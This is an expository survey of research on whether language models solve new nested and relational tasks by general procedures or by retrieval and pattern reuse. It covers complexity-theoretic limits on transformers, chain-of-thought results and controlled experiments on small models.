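# Whether language models solve new recursive and relational tasks or reapply patterns learned in training

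## What it means to solve a new task rather than repeat a learned pattern

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word, part of a word or symbol) is to come next. Models built on this operation now evaluate formulas, follow rules that a user has just invented and solve logic puzzles, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model may have learned a procedure that works on every problem of a given type, or it may be reusing an answer or template from very similar text in its training data. Both methods produce the same output on ordinary problems, so researchers can't tell from a correct answer alone which one the model used.

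The public evidence is mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts an Apple team's finding that models' accuracy collapses on surprisingly simple problems with models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in May 2026.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. During training, it predicts the next token of a text, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules for arithmetic or logic, so the network learned whatever it can do with a formula because that improved its predictions.

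Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design with a fixed number of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token in the text and updates it with information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains attention as matching a query at each position against a key at every other position. The better the match, the more of that other position's content flows across. A single pass through all the layers produces one token, and it uses the same number of layers whether the question is hard or easy.

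Longer computations become possible when the model writes intermediate text before its answer. This text is a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the process exactly. Let f map a text to its next token, and let the dot join a token to the end of a text. Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

A language model generates text by running the network, appending the resulting token, and running the network again on the longer text. Each token can carry the result of one step to all later passes. Many developers now follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This usually produces a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's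 R1 as prominent examples.

### Three small tasks

The expression add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10 has a recursion depth of three because it has three operations, one inside another. "Modulo 10" means keeping only the remainder after division by ten. The innermost operation, double(2), comes first and gives 4. The square of 4 is 16, which leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7. No step can start before the one inside it has finished. A model with a chain of thought can write 4, then 6, then 7, doing one step at a time, while a model that answers at once has to do all three in a single pass. Researchers use similar expressions, such as ((1 + 2) * (3 + 4)) in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which equals 1 modulo 10.

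In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) give a model the truth table of an operator with a made-up name and ask for the value of an expression that uses it. With one such operator, BLIF, the expression A BLIF B is true only when A is true and B is false. If A is true, B false and C true, then (A BLIF B) BLIF C reduces to true BLIF true, which is false. BLIF is a novel operator, meaning that the prompt defines its name or rule and the designers intend it to be absent from the training data.

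Other tasks have no obvious order of steps. Ann, Bill and Claire live in houses 1, 2 and 3, one to a house. Ann lives next door to Bill, Bill does not live in house 1, and Claire's house number is higher than Ann's. The only arrangement that fits is Ann in house 1, Bill in house 2 and Claire in house 3. Removing any clue leaves at least two possible arrangements, so the solver must use all three. Psychologists measure this kind of load by relational complexity, the smallest number of independent elements that one must consider together to apply a relation.

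### Retrieval, pattern reuse and general procedures

Suppose a model answers 7 to the nested expression above. It may have done so by *retrieval*, meaning that it stored this answer, or a close variant, during training and reproduced it when prompted. If the 2 is changed to a 4, the correct answer becomes 5 (the steps are 8, 4, 5), but a model relying on retrieval would still answer 7, or guess. Changing the 2 to a 3 would not rule out retrieval, because the steps are then 6, 6 and 7, and a model that had only stored the 7 would pass.

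Editing the numbers in known problems is a common test for retrieval. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models that answered an edited problem without writing a new reasoning trace still gave the original answer about 30% of the time. With a new trace, the share for R1-Qwen-32B fell below 20% in most languages. So some retrieval was going on, and it cannot have been the whole story. (A low rate of old answers does not by itself show that the new answers were right.)

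*Pattern reuse* means applying a learned template or rule of thumb that works on inputs resembling the training data and fails on others. Suppose a network was trained only on expressions of the form add(square(double(n)), 1), where n is a digit and only the last digit of each result is kept. It could get every one right with a ten-entry table from n to the result (0 gives 1, 1 gives 5, 2 gives 7, and so on), without doubling or squaring anything. Such a table is a shortcut, a rule simpler than the intended one that agrees with it on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. If the two inner functions are swapped, the table still gives 7 for n = 2, but the correct value of add(double(square(2)), 1) is 9.

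Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make one version of this idea precise. Both double(2) and double(7) equal 4 modulo 10, so either can replace the other in a larger expression without changing the result. A learner that has seen the two behave alike in some contexts can swap them in a new one. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of the data as the inputs that can be reached from the training examples by a chain of such swaps. In their experiments on small networks, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance. They had filled the tasks with random tables so that no other regularity could help. The result therefore shows the limit of swapping but leaves open what else a network might learn. Chang and colleagues name two mechanisms that generalize beyond the coverage. One uses a property of an operation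 that holds for all inputs, such as the irrelevance of order in addition, and the other reuses one learned operation at different places in a computation.

A *general procedure* is a learned computation that gives the correct answer for every input to a task, including kinds of input absent from training. A model using one would answer 5 for the changed number and 9 for the changed order, and its accuracy would not drop on inputs beyond the range of its training data.

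A model's written steps can't show which of these explanations is right, because a model can also imitate the look of a derivation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that chains of thought approximate the chains seen in training and fail as test questions move out of distribution, that is, as they come to differ systematically from the training data. They support this with a theorem that the expected test error is at most the training error plus 2BΔ plus a term for sampling noise, where B is the largest possible error on one question and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures the distance between the training and test distributions. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on error. When no test question could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem is consistent with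 any result from perfect success to total failure. Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from the experiments, most of which Zhao and colleagues ran on models they trained from scratch.

### Why one model can do all of these

The three explanations are compatible. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered ones that look like riddles but call for a literal answer. Given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, which is hard to explain except by retrieval. The models probably had nothing stored to retrieve for the altered riddles, yet eight of the nine still reused the riddle pattern, searching for an inventive solution more than a third of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on the large majority of the altered riddles.

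A model can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) scored 99.5% at a chain depth of five on both familiar operators and operators with new names. It answered in a single token for AND and OR, but wrote more than 300 tokens on average for each of the new names. Rao and colleagues call the one-token answers retrieval. That conclusion may be premature, since a chain of ANDs is true exactly when every variable in it is true, and the model could check that in a single pass without having stored the answer.

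A model can use the same mechanisms to memorize answers and to compute them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies small models trained on four-digit addition and two-step relational questions with some wrong answers mixed in. The models kept their general mechanisms and relied on them to memorize the wrong answers. This complicates testing for memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compares old Chinese *xiehouyu* riddles with newly written ones of matched difficulty, and notes that the drop in accuracy from old to new gives only a lower bound on memorization. A model that has memorized the old riddles and can also work out the new ones shows no drop.

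The explanations also mix for a more basic reason. Ordinary text often introduces a term and then uses it, and a network that learns to apply whatever definition came earlier will predict such passages better than one that learns each term separately. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe learning from the prompt as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. A model may therefore handle the new operator BLIF correctly because training gave it a general way of applying definitions it has never seen. Whether that skill counts as a general procedure depends on how unfamiliar a definition can get before the model fails to apply it.

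### Four grades of novelty

The smallest change is to use new values, such as a 4 in place of the 2 in the same expression. This can reveal a stored answer, but the ten-entry table above would still give the right result.

New combinations of known parts are more demanding. The model has seen doubling, squaring and adding in training, but never in this order. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train models on finding the greatest common divisor of integers and, separately, on polynomial problems, then test them on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

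A task can also be new because it is deeper or longer than those in training. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) defines length as the number of operations in an expression and depth as the number of levels they nest. The expression add(double(2), square(3)) has three operations, like the worked example, but a depth of only two, because the doubling and the squaring can be done in parallel. In the paper's experiments, a small GPT-2 model was trained on Boolean expressions with at most five operations and tested on larger ones. The correlation of accuracy with depth averaged −0.92, compared with −0.21 for length.

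New rules depart furthest from learned patterns. Suppose "square" now means cubing a number, so that 4 becomes 64 and leaves 4. The worked expression then comes to 5, but a model that falls back on the usual meaning still answers 7. An invented name has no usual meaning to fall back on, but the rule it names may not be new. In their test, Rao and colleagues included ZENT, which is the familiar exclusive "or" under another name, to see whether the name alone causes trouble. Even BLIF is just "A and not B". There are only sixteen Boolean operators on two inputs, and logic textbooks cover them all.

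Sun and colleagues draw the lines differently, with a category for problems that keep the same rules but need a new strategy. One example is counting all the arrangements of some letters and subtracting the impossible ones, when the training problems were solved case by case. Any such grading requires knowing what was in the training data. If the data included the test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination, a question meant as a new combination may be an old one. Researchers can check for this when they train their own small models, but mostly can't when they test commercial ones.

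### The argument of 1988

The dispute predates language models. In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism proposed to explain the mind with networks of simple units, the ancestors of today's neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned a language by memorizing a phrase book, however, could well understand one and not the other. Thoughts made of reusable parts would explain why the two abilities come together, while thoughts stored whole would not.

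Inference also depends on parts keeping the same meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks do not guarantee such constant parts and so allow "punctate" minds, which are bundles of unrelated abilities. They concluded that, since real minds are not like that, a network could at most be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

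A toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, and retold by Russin and colleagues, shows how to test whether a speaker has memorized sentences or can combine words. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker has memorized the meaning of each sentence, while another knows the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so telling them apart requires a new one. If both are taught the sentence Fz, which contains a new name, z, only the second speaker should then understand Gz, which combines z with another predicate from the language. Later experiments on neural networks, including the SCAN test, which uses artificial commands, similarly hold out some combinations from training.

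Connectionists had several answers. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that their colleagues had repeatedly built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. David Chalmers objected that the argument, as stated, would deny systematicity even to a network that implements a symbol system, which everyone agrees a network can do. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Aizawa's argument that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, because having reusable parts does not entail that a system can form any of the related thoughts.

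Researchers still debate Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge to neural networks. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress that the challenge was to explain why minds always behave systematically, and that the 1988 paper never denied that networks could do so. A list that happens to contain every sentence of a small language does not explain why minds are systematic. Griffiths and colleagues find that, in behavior, the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, and that large language models show little of the piecemeal ability that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. Both can be right, since one position concerns explanation and the other behavior. Whether a model solves new tasks is a question about its behavior and internal workings, which can be answered without a theory of human thought.

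People lose track of sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory rather than the lack of a recursive grammar, and observed that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that similar arguments may apply to some failures of neural networks on long inputs. A chain of thought helps a model much as pencil and paper help a person, so a model that fails in a single pass but succeeds with written steps may have had the procedure all along and lacked the room to carry it out.

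## Theoretical limits on evaluating nested expressions

Computations within a transformer layer can't use each other's results, so steps that depend on one another must happen in different layers, and the number of layers is fixed. Formulas, however, can be nested to any depth. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, use this mismatch to prove theorems about what a transformer can compute in one pass. These theorems hold for any weights, so better training data can't remove the limits.

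### One layer

The easiest limit to prove concerns a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then lists professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The answer is f(g(x)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession. Two layers could compute this, with the first bringing "Helen" to the position of the word "John" and the second looking up Helen's profession. A single layer has to fetch the profession before "Helen" has arrived, so it would have to bring back enough information about everyone's profession to answer for any possible mother.

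Peng and colleagues use a communication game to derive a limit on how well a transformer layer can evaluate f(g(x)). Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and both can send messages to Xavier, who knows x and must work out f(g(x)). Even if Grace tells Xavier the value of g(x), Faye doesn't know which value of f he needs, so she has to send the whole function. If f assigns one of n professions to each of n people, there are nⁿ possible functions, and specifying one takes n log₂ n bits. In the transformer, Faye's message corresponds to the information that attention carries over from the list of professions. Each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms running in parallel) carries d numbers plus one for normalization, at p bits each, so H heads carry H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must answer some prompts wrongly. Over random functions and queries, its error rate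 is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of missing bits.

A layer with four heads, each carrying 64 numbers at 16 bits, can carry 4 × 65 × 16 = 4,160 bits. A list of professions for 1,000 people needs about 9,966 bits, so the layer errs at least 19% of the time. With 96 heads of 128 numbers, closer to the size of a real model, the capacity is about 198,000 bits, and the bound implies no errors until the list reaches roughly 14,000 people.

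This result needs no unproved assumption, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for more than one layer. They also note that the proof barely uses g. The same argument covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and then asks where Einstein was born, provided the answer has to appear at the last token. The bound is therefore about having to look something up before knowing what to look for, and composition is one case of that. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to L layers by treating each layer as one round of messages and lengthening the chain of functions to match. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts it to a single layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer.

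### Many layers, and the classes TC0 and NC1

The standard tool for analyzing a full transformer is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

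A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³. NC1 has the same kind of bound on the number of gates, but each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth can grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a constant number of levels. NC1 contains all of TC0, because two-input gates can do a threshold gate's counting in depth proportional to log n. Nobody has proved that NC1 contains any problem outside TC0.

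Transformers fall in the smaller class. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any log-precision transformer. In such a transformer, the number of bits in each internal number is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to store a token's position, but too little to store the whole of a long text at one position. Roughly, the proof works because attention adds up numbers from n positions, threshold gates can do that at constant depth, and a fixed stack of layers multiplies the depth by a constant. (The circuits are also uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate the circuit for every n.) Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, so the parallelism that makes huge models quick to train would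 also keep their computations shallow.

Buss (1987), in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME*, proved that evaluating a nested Boolean formula is complete for alternating log time, which is the same class as uniform NC1, the larger class. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a very simple translation turns every other problem in the class into it. Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990), in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*, gave a new version of the proof and used the same approach for arithmetic formulas.

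This problem is in NC1 even though a formula's recursion depth can be a sizeable fraction of its length. A circuit of logarithmic depth has far too few levels to evaluate such a formula from the inside out, but it can combine operations before their inputs have been computed. Suppose eight one-input operations modulo 10, such as doubling or squaring, are nested. Each is a table with ten entries, and two neighboring tables can be merged into one. Merging four pairs at the same time, then two, then one takes three rounds instead of eight steps. For expressions in general, *A universal tree balancing theorem* (2017) describes a first stage, in TC0, that rewrites the expression to have logarithmic depth, and a second stage that evaluates the result. A single pass through a language model may well have the resources for the rewriting, but it probably lacks enough layers for the rounds of evaluation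 that follow.

If a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass, formula evaluation would be in TC0. Because formula evaluation is NC1-complete, everything in NC1 would then be in TC0 too, and the two classes would be equal. If they differ, no such transformer exists. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove the same for arithmetic modulo a prime number. If the classes differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an expression length at which no such transformer gets every answer right.

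The condition that the two classes differ is still a conjecture. Feng and colleagues call their equality "widely regarded as impossible", and most theorists would probably agree, but conjectures in this field are sometimes refuted. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many other hardness results depended on that hypothesis, though none of the limits described here do. A proof that the two classes differ may be a long way off. In November Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

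### What extra layers buy

The argument above keeps the number of layers fixed as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that if the number of layers instead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, transformers can do two tasks that are probably impossible with a fixed number. One is recognizing regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The transformer first finds all pairs of points joined by a path of at most two links, then combines those paths to find pairs joined by at most four. Each round doubles the maximum path length, so a network of n points needs about log₂ n rounds.

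For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers for 262,144. (They give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) For checking whether a path connects two points in a graph, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, but the construction also adds n³ blank tokens for n points. That is over two million tokens for 128 points, which makes the construction less practical.

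Widening the network helps much less than adding layers. If the number of layers stays fixed, any polynomial increase in width leaves the transformer inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal checked this on trained networks with a task in which each token is a reshuffling of five objects and the network must report the combined effect so far. They trained on 100 million sequences and, for each depth and width, recorded how far into a sequence the best network stayed at least 95% accurate. Staying accurate for twice as many tokens took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction, so on this task training found solutions about as efficient as the theory allows. Doubling the width added only about seven tokens.

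The 2025 paper leaves Boolean formulas to future work. But evaluating them is complete for NC1, as are the hardest regular languages, which suggests that a logarithmic number of layers is about right for formulas too. It would probably not be enough for evaluating circuits, which is harder because a circuit can use an intermediate result many times, while a formula uses each one once.

### What written steps buy

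A chain of thought adds serial computation without adding layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the number of layers limits how many serial computations a transformer can perform without written steps, and that writing T steps raises this number to T.

The gain from chain of thought depends on how many tokens the model writes. In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that writing about log n tokens for an input of length n adds very little, and a later result shows that such transformers can still solve only problems in TC0. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough to recognize every regular language. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the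 standard mathematical model of a computer, so a calculation of t steps takes t tokens. The proof idealizes attention and slightly generalizes the way layers normalize their inputs. A Turing machine can evaluate a fully bracketed Boolean formula in a number of steps proportional to its length by keeping a stack of unfinished parts. So in principle, a chain of thought proportional in length to the formula is enough to evaluate it, which a transformer probably can't do in a single pass.

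Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for steps that look like ordinary written arithmetic. Their transformer rewrites the expression repeatedly, carrying out one operation each time. Modulo 11, (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) becomes 3 × (3 + 4), then 3 × 7, then 10. They prove that a transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and a width that does not grow with the expression's length can do this for expressions of any given length. An expression with k operations takes k lines, and most of each line is copied from the one before, so the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the expression's length.

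They also trained transformers on this task, on systems of linear equations and on two standard problems in algorithm design. Transformers that had to answer immediately mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on worked solutions learned all four tasks and handled inputs longer than those in training, which is some evidence that they learned more than the distribution of answers.

The number of steps also has lower limits. Peng and colleagues show that when a single layer must apply one function repeatedly, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), where n is the number of values the function can take. No polynomial number of steps is enough when the answer itself is exponentially long, as with the full list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

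### A network of 280 parameters

Most of these proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't provide a network to train. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, by Takuya Ito and colleagues at IBM Research, provides one with a single layer that runs repeatedly, removing the deepest level of nesting each time. The version for Boolean formulas has only 280 learnable parameters.

Consider ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼0)), where 1 is true, 0 is false, and the operators are "or", "and" and "not". The network first finds how deeply each token is nested by counting brackets from the left and from the right. The counts are highest in (1 ∨ 0) and (∼0), so the network evaluates these two parts first. Attention works inside each part separately and adds up its contents at the position of the operator. The tally at the ∨ is one "or", one 1 and one 0. A small feed-forward network then acts as a truth table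 and turns each tally into a value, which is 1 for both parts. These values replace the two parts, leaving (1 ∧ 1). The second iteration turns this into 1, and the network stops because no brackets are left.

Ito and colleagues prove that, with hand-chosen weights, the network computes the exact value of any valid expression of depth d in d iterations. This is consistent with the limit on fixed-depth transformers because the number of iterations grows with the nesting depth. The network doesn't use the rebalancing trick, so in the worst case it needs about one iteration for every three tokens.

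They then started from random weights and trained only on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Nine of ten training runs reached an exact solution on Boolean formulas, all ten did on arithmetic modulo 10, and nine of ten did on ListOps, a test with nested operations such as taking the maximum of a list. The trained networks scored 100% on every task at every depth from 3 to 30. Each depth had 100 problems, and the longest problem had more than 41,000 tokens. Memory limits prevented deeper tests. Within this class of inputs, the networks learned a fully general procedure from very shallow examples.

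But the designers built in much of that procedure, including the counting that tracks depth, the rule that only the deepest parts can be evaluated, the repeated passes and the signal to stop. They also forced the most important weights to be values such as −1, 0 and 1, which is why the solutions are exact. The model still had to learn which tokens open and close a bracket, which kinds of token attention should connect, and the truth tables. The inputs also made the task easier, because full parentheses show an expression's structure explicitly. Ordinary formulas often leave some of it to conventions, such as multiplying before adding, and English sentences leave the reader to infer nearly all of it.

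The tally also limits which operators the network can learn, because it loses the order of the operands. Order doesn't matter for "and" and "or", but it does for BLIF, the made-up operator from the previous section. "True BLIF false" is true, while "false BLIF true" is false. Since both expressions have the same tally, the network as built could not learn BLIF.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that repeated passes and explicit brackets are not enough to solve deeper expressions without the built-in parts. Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers, which also apply the same weights repeatedly, on the same shallow expressions and told them the correct depth at test time. They tried three ways of encoding position and kept the runs that had learned both training depths. At depth 3, accuracy was between 50% and 61% on Boolean formulas, where guessing gives 50%, and between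 10% and 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy on ListOps was slightly better at depth 3, at 37% to 43%, but fell to 12% or less at depth 10.

### From theorems to working models

A proof that good weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them, as the looped transformers illustrate. Nothing in the theory makes three levels of nesting hard for a looped transformer, so these networks most likely learned a shortcut that works at depths 1 and 2. Training did find good solutions in the experiment on reshuffled objects, which used 100 million sequences, and in those of Feng and colleagues, which used worked solutions. The equivalence with P is even further from practice. It shows that some transformer can carry out any polynomial-time procedure by writing out the steps, but a given model's written steps may still follow a shortcut.

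The negative results also leave open how often a real model will fail and how long a formula must be before it does. "Cannot evaluate every formula" means only that the transformer gets at least one formula, of some unknown length, wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) warn that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short, and an expression with three nested operations is far smaller than what dozens of layers could handle. If a deployed model gets such an expression wrong in a single pass, the difference between TC0 and NC1 is almost certainly not the reason, and the model's training is a more likely cause.

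Problems that are hard in the worst case can also often be solved in practice. Peng and colleagues give the example of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. Although 3-SAT is a standard hard problem, existing programs solve many very large instances because decades of work went into methods that exploit the kinds of instances people have.

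## Experiments on small models whose training data is fully known

Only experiments can show whether a network learns a general procedure in training. In the cleanest design, a program generates the problems. The experimenter trains a network only on some of them, then tests it on kinds of problem missing from the training set.

When the training data is fully known, experimenters can be certain that a held-out problem is new to the network, so it cannot have stored the answer. If a template fits the training data as well as the intended rule does, they can also work out what the template would answer on a new problem and check whether the network makes that mistake. Outsiders can do neither with a commercial model because they can't see its training data. However, the networks in these experiments are mostly small and trained only on the task, so their failures may not carry over to a model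 trained on much of the internet.

### From SCAN to fragments of computations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) tested Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint. Their SCAN data set has about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk left" becomes a left turn followed by a step. They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for text before the transformer. When they picked the training commands at random, their best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

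Lake and Baroni then left particular combinations out of the training set. In one version, it included "jump" only as a command on its own, along with "walk twice", "run left" and many others. The networks could carry out "jump" and "walk twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When they held out "turn left" in the same way, accuracy was about 90%. Their explanation was that left turns also occur in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had practiced that action in many settings. In a separate test of length, the best network trained on commands that take up to 22 actions got about a fifth of the longer commands right.

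Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed an explanation for such failures in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They drew each computation as a graph, with one node per step, for multi-digit multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a standard optimization problem. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on smaller problems, it did almost perfectly on problems of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the working. They then checked how often the fragment of computation leading up to each of the model's steps had occurred in the training set. Fragments leading to correct steps had occurred more often than fragments leading to wrong ones. They concluded that models match and combine fragments of computations seen in training, without learning the procedure.

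This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Short, simple fragments recur more often and are also easier to compute, so a network with a general but error-prone procedure could show the same correlation. Because errors compound, a network that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step problem correctly only about 37% of the time, so low accuracy on large problems doesn't by itself show that the network used a shortcut. Dziri and colleagues also knew their own fine-tuning data but not everything GPT-3 had been trained on before.

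### Depth and length

The accuracy of a small GPT-2 trained by He on Boolean expressions fell much more consistently with depth than with length. The model had to output true or false immediately, without a chain of thought, so the result concerns what it could do in a single pass.

The underlying accuracies are more informative than the average correlations (−0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length). With seven operations, two more than in training, accuracy (50% for guessing) was 70% at depth 4, 57% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 48% at depth 7. With depth fixed at 4, accuracy fell from 100% at five operations to 86% at six and 70% at seven, then stayed between 66% and 80% up to thirteen. Nearly all the loss from added length therefore came just past the training limit. The length correlation understates this loss because it measures how well a straight line fits, and accuracy dropped sharply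 and then levelled off. Each depth correlation rests on only three or four points, although the same decline appeared at all nine lengths.

He's explanation is that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, so a transformer can't handle expressions deeper than its number of layers. Readings from inside the network partly support this, since the correct answer emerged in later layers when the expression was deeper. But He also compared networks with between four and eight layers, and their accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point at any depth up to 10. If the number of layers were the limit, doubling it should have improved accuracy. More likely, the networks learned a rule that works only at the depths covered in training, and He too suspects surface-level pattern matching.

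He then split the work between two networks, one that finds an innermost operation and one that evaluates it, and ran the pair repeatedly. At depth 12, the pair reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for a network that answered in one step. This is an improvement, but still far short of a general procedure.

### Two views of one computation

Writing out the steps doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it matters how much of its own earlier work a network can access while it writes.

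One example is the expression add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10. Its full trace opens a call for square(double(2)), and inside that a call for double(2). The inner call returns 4, the outer call returns 6, and the trace ends with 7. An ordinary chain-of-thought learner trains on this trace as one continuous text, so at every token it can attend to all earlier tokens.

The alternative is a recursive model, which trains on the same trace split into separate contexts. One context contains double(2) and its answer, 4. The context for the squaring receives the 4 but not the steps that produced it, and the outermost context receives only the 6. At test time, a simple program opens a new context whenever the network writes a call, and passes the answer back when the call ends.

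Everything else was nearly the same. Both learners were six-layer transformers with about 11 million parameters, trained on the same expressions. Yang and colleagues generated these expressions from a library of 21 functions. Three of the functions are recursive, so a short expression can produce a very long trace.

### The shortest rule that fits

Yang and colleagues explain what should happen by imagining a learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data, with length measured in bits. A standard theorem says how well such a learner does on new examples from the same source. If it trains on n independent examples and chooses a rule of ℓ bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

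(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.7%. The limit depends on the length of the chosen rule, so a learner's ability to express a huge number of other rules barely raises it.

This suggests that seeing the full trace should not hurt performance on familiar kinds of problem. Yang and colleagues prove, using an idealized form of attention, that a transformer reading the whole trace can pick out the current subproblem and then apply the recursive model's rule, with a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more parameters. The intended rule is therefore almost as short for this transformer as for the recursive model. In their experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but ordinary chain of thought matched it once the training set was large enough.

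The theorem's guarantee does not extend to problems from a different source, where preferring short rules can lead to wrong answers. Suppose the task is to recognize strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits the training set perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

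A full trace contains many more places to find such a shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is short enough, it must go wrong on a subproblem that the learner has already met. Let Π(x) be the part of the trace x that contains the current subproblem, and let g be the correct rule for subproblems, so that the right output is g(Π(x)). Suppose a learner finds a rule f that reads whole traces, is correct on all the training traces, and is shorter than every rule that fits the same data by reading Π(x) alone. Then, for at least one training trace x, f is right on x and wrong on Π(x), the same subproblem presented by itself.

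The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f is correct on all these isolated subproblems. Then f, applied to Π(x), is itself a rule that uses only subproblems and fits the training data. This contradicts the assumption that f is shorter than every such rule, since f can't be shorter than itself.

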